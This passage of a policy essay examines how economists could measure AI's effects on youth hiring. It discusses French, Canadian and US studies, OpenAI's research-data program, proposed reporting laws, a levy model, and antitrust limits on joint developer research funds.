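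France's central bank found a similar pattern. In October 2026 it published *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that report heavy AI use isn't significantly different from employment at other firms. The 75,000 figure doesn't measure how many of those young people found temporary work instead.

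More reassuringly, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general hiring slump would produce that pattern but could also hide a modest effect of AI.

The Budget Lab at Yale used the US government's monthly household survey to ask whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast. In October 2025 it found no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT. The survey represents the whole country better than one payroll company's customers do, but it includes few young people in any one occupation. The mix of occupations also doesn't show changes within an occupation. For example, accounting firms could hire fewer juniors and keep more senior staff without changing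 the total number of accountants.

DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly. More money for outside economists wouldn't fix either problem, but it could keep measurement going long enough to catch a large effect early. The Stanford team now plans to update its main results every month.

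### What outsiders can't see

Suppose half of a country's accounting firms buy AI agents and cut junior hiring by 30%, while the other half change nothing. Junior hiring falls by 15% overall. It would also fall by 15% if a recession made every firm cut by that much, and an economist who sees only the total can't tell which happened. A list of the firms that bought agents would help a lot, although those firms might differ from the others in other ways that affect hiring. AI developers know who their business customers are and how much each one uses their products.

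A public body can get some of this information by asking employers. The Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 firms in early 2026, and Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Such surveys make economists less dependent on developers. But a manager may have only a rough idea of how many tasks the firm's agents complete, whereas the developer has a record of every request because it bills for them.

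Payroll records and surveys also show a change only after employers have made it. Anthropic must have known before November 9 that its next model would complete about twice as many freelance projects to a professional's standard as the previous one. With a few months' notice, an economist could have recorded how firms in those fields were hiring beforehand. A developer's plans for products and prices would give even earlier warning, but developers most want to keep those plans from rivals.

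The US government may learn some of them in private. An executive order of June 2, 2026, led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced systems. By September 9 the administration still hadn't published the framework, and in a letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition urged President Trump to release it. A confidential review could help officials prepare, but outside economists would learn nothing from it.

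### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI has the most detailed public scheme for sharing data with outside economists. OpenAI (2026) launched the scheme, called the Exchange, in June to produce "credible, independent evidence" on AI's economic effects. Its priorities for choosing projects include some uncomfortable subjects, such as which occupations AI is displacing, who isn't benefiting and whether AI concentrates market power.

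OpenAI (2026) offers each project a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor. Researchers sign a nondisclosure agreement to use approved data, and they keep control of the study's design and analysis. However, they must share interim findings with OpenAI. OpenAI also reviews publications, which it says is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

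The last condition is the vaguest. A privacy breach is fairly easy to define, but a company could ask for more context whenever it disliked a result. University contracts with drug companies often address this problem by giving the sponsor a fixed period, such as 60 days, to comment before the researchers publish. OpenAI could adopt the same rule without exposing any user's data.

The first researchers don't appear to have been chosen for loyalty. OpenAI lists 14 projects, including ones led by Edward Miguel of Berkeley, Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Antonin Bergeaud, a coauthor of the French study. About 3% of the nearly 500 applications succeeded.

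A shortage of good proposals, or of staff time to approve and prepare data, is a more likely reason for that low number than a shortage of money. The longest projects OpenAI describes last 12 months, and one with a single assistant would receive $115,000. At that rate, all 14 would cost about $1.6 million, and 500 would cost $57.5 million, less than a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's initial $250 million pledge. The 12-month maximum rules out studies that follow young accountants through the first years of their careers.

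A government could choose the researchers instead. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators vet researchers who want data from very large online platforms and search engines, and the company must then give the data to those who are approved. But the law covers research on risks such as illegal content and harm to elections or public health, so lawmakers would have to widen it to cover a study of layoffs.

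### What governments could fund or require

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers issued a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Anton Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham organized it. One of these economists had joined Anthropic and another had left OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), a Reuters report, lists Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson among the signatories. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind and Jack Clark of Anthropic also signed.

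ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports on a statement whose signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Korinek argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The signatories call for deeper research and for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing people.

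The statement is only four sentences long, which probably helped it attract signatories who disagree about a lot, but its brevity is also a weakness. Neither news report mentions a budget, a deadline or a duty for developers to release data. Friar, Dean and Clark all work for companies that could provide some of that research or data, and signing didn't commit those companies to anything.

The Trump administration had already planned to track AI's effects on work. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the Labor Department to create an AI Workforce Research Hub and asked federal statistical agencies to study the subject with data they already collect. This is a sensible use of public money, because the agencies have payroll and tax records that no developer can match. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Census Bureau data show patterns broadly consistent with the Stanford findings.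 But the agencies' existing data include little about which AI products a firm uses or what its AI agents do.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would make large employers report AI-related layoffs and other job effects to the Labor Department every quarter. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if it hasn't become law by then. A count of layoffs alone would miss most of what economists have found so far, since young people in the United States and France seem to be losing out through reduced hiring. Employers could also report the jobs they left unfilled because of AI. But managers often have several reasons for not hiring, and a company that expects criticism can cite a reason other than AI.

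Public funding for AI research has often gone to problems other than AI's effects on society. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* argues that academics need computing power, data and better pay to stay at the forefront of AI. It cites a planned US program, the National AI Research Resource, with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Most of the paper's figures end by 2022, but the type of funding still matters. An economist studying accountants needs records and several years of salary, so a program that mainly buys computing power would help little. Brookings also recommends giving academics access to audit the most consequential commercial systems, which is closer to what research on AI's effects needs.

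### Which remedy fits which cause

Whether a remedy works depends on why the developer didn't do the research. Consider three invented studies that each cost $10 million:

- A customer study of how accounting firms use AI would earn the developer $12 million.
- A career study that follows young accountants would earn it $5 million.
- A layoff study of which customers cut jobs after buying AI agents would earn it $5 million if it kept the results private, but would cost it $20 million in new rules and bad press if it published them.

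Publication doesn't change what the first two earn. In a race, another dollar spent on speed returns $1.50, so the developer does none of the three.

| Remedy | Customer study | Career study | Layoff study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule cuts the return on speed to $1.10 | Done | Not done | Not done |
| Government pays the developer 70% of the cost | Done | Done | Done but kept private |
| Government pays 70% and requires publication | Done | Done | Not done |
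| Government funds outsiders, who get no developer data | Not done | Done | Not done |
| Government funds outsiders, who get the data and may publish | Done | Done | Done |

The common rule helps only with the customer study, which was profitable but less profitable than speed. Some benefits of the career study go to students and colleges instead of the developer, so someone else has to pay for them. With the 70% subsidy, the developer pays $3 million for a study that earns it $5 million, a return of $1.67 per dollar, which is higher than the return on speed. Economists can also do the career study from payroll records, so outside funding works even without the developer's help.

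The layoff study is the hardest to get and may be the most useful to a legislator. A duty to publish makes the developer avoid it, much as we would expect from Polinsky and Shavell's model of product risks. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects led by independent organizations. Grants like these can pay for good work on policy, but an economist studying layoffs also needs the developer's customer records to see which employers bought agents. The study needs outside funding, access to data and freedom to publish.

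A levy could address both rivalry and spillovers. In the contest model used earlier, suppose each unit of spending on speed also costs a developer a charge t. Total spending on speed becomes

X = V(N − 1)/(N(v + t)),

where V is the prize, N the number of developers and v the private return on research. With two developers, a prize of 2 and a private return of 1, a charge of 1 halves spending on speed from 1 to 0.5. It also raises 0.5 in revenue, which could pay for research that no developer would fund.

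A charge that heavy would meet strong resistance, but a much smaller one would be enough to pay for research. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a 0.5% levy on computing costs would raise almost $200 million a year, as much as the company's whole initial pledge. The levy would barely slow the company down, so it would remedy spillovers but not the race.

Gan finds another way to weaken rivalry. If every developer immediately published its findings about how to make models more capable, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they released. Even if publishing did slow the race, developers might spend the freed resources on selling AI instead of studying its effects.

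### The White House accord and antitrust law

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Gan notes that companies don't have to publish the audit results.

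None of the terms Mascellino and Gan describe mention jobs or impact research, so a company could close its economics team and still keep every promise in the accord. The text does allow for later laws, and Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use those meetings to agree on a shared format for usage statistics, so that economists could compare Google's 10% automation figure with Anthropic's 45%.

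Joint commitments carry a legal risk in the United States, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The claim may not be sound, but the prospect of a lawsuit can make a company's lawyers cautious.

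Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter useful cooperation even where the fear is unfounded. The paper covers joint testing, shared incident reports, pooled computing power and agreed pauses, and it favors clearer guidance or new legal protection for such work. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* that, in November 2026, most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

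Impact research should be among the easier subjects for developers to cooperate on. An agreement to slow down limits what the companies sell, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent, but a joint fund for labor economists doesn't limit output or fix prices. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying research ventures and standard-setting get a "rule of reason" review, in which courts weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose AI Safety Fund supports independent safety research. They could set up a similar fund for impact research without waiting for a new law.

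Pooling usage data is riskier, because a developer could learn which customers its rivals serve and how much those customers buy. A statistical agency could collect each developer's records separately, match them with payroll data and release only totals. The developers wouldn't see one another's data or choose which results were published. If the law required them to hand over the records, none could gain an advantage by refusing, and they wouldn't need an agreement among themselves.
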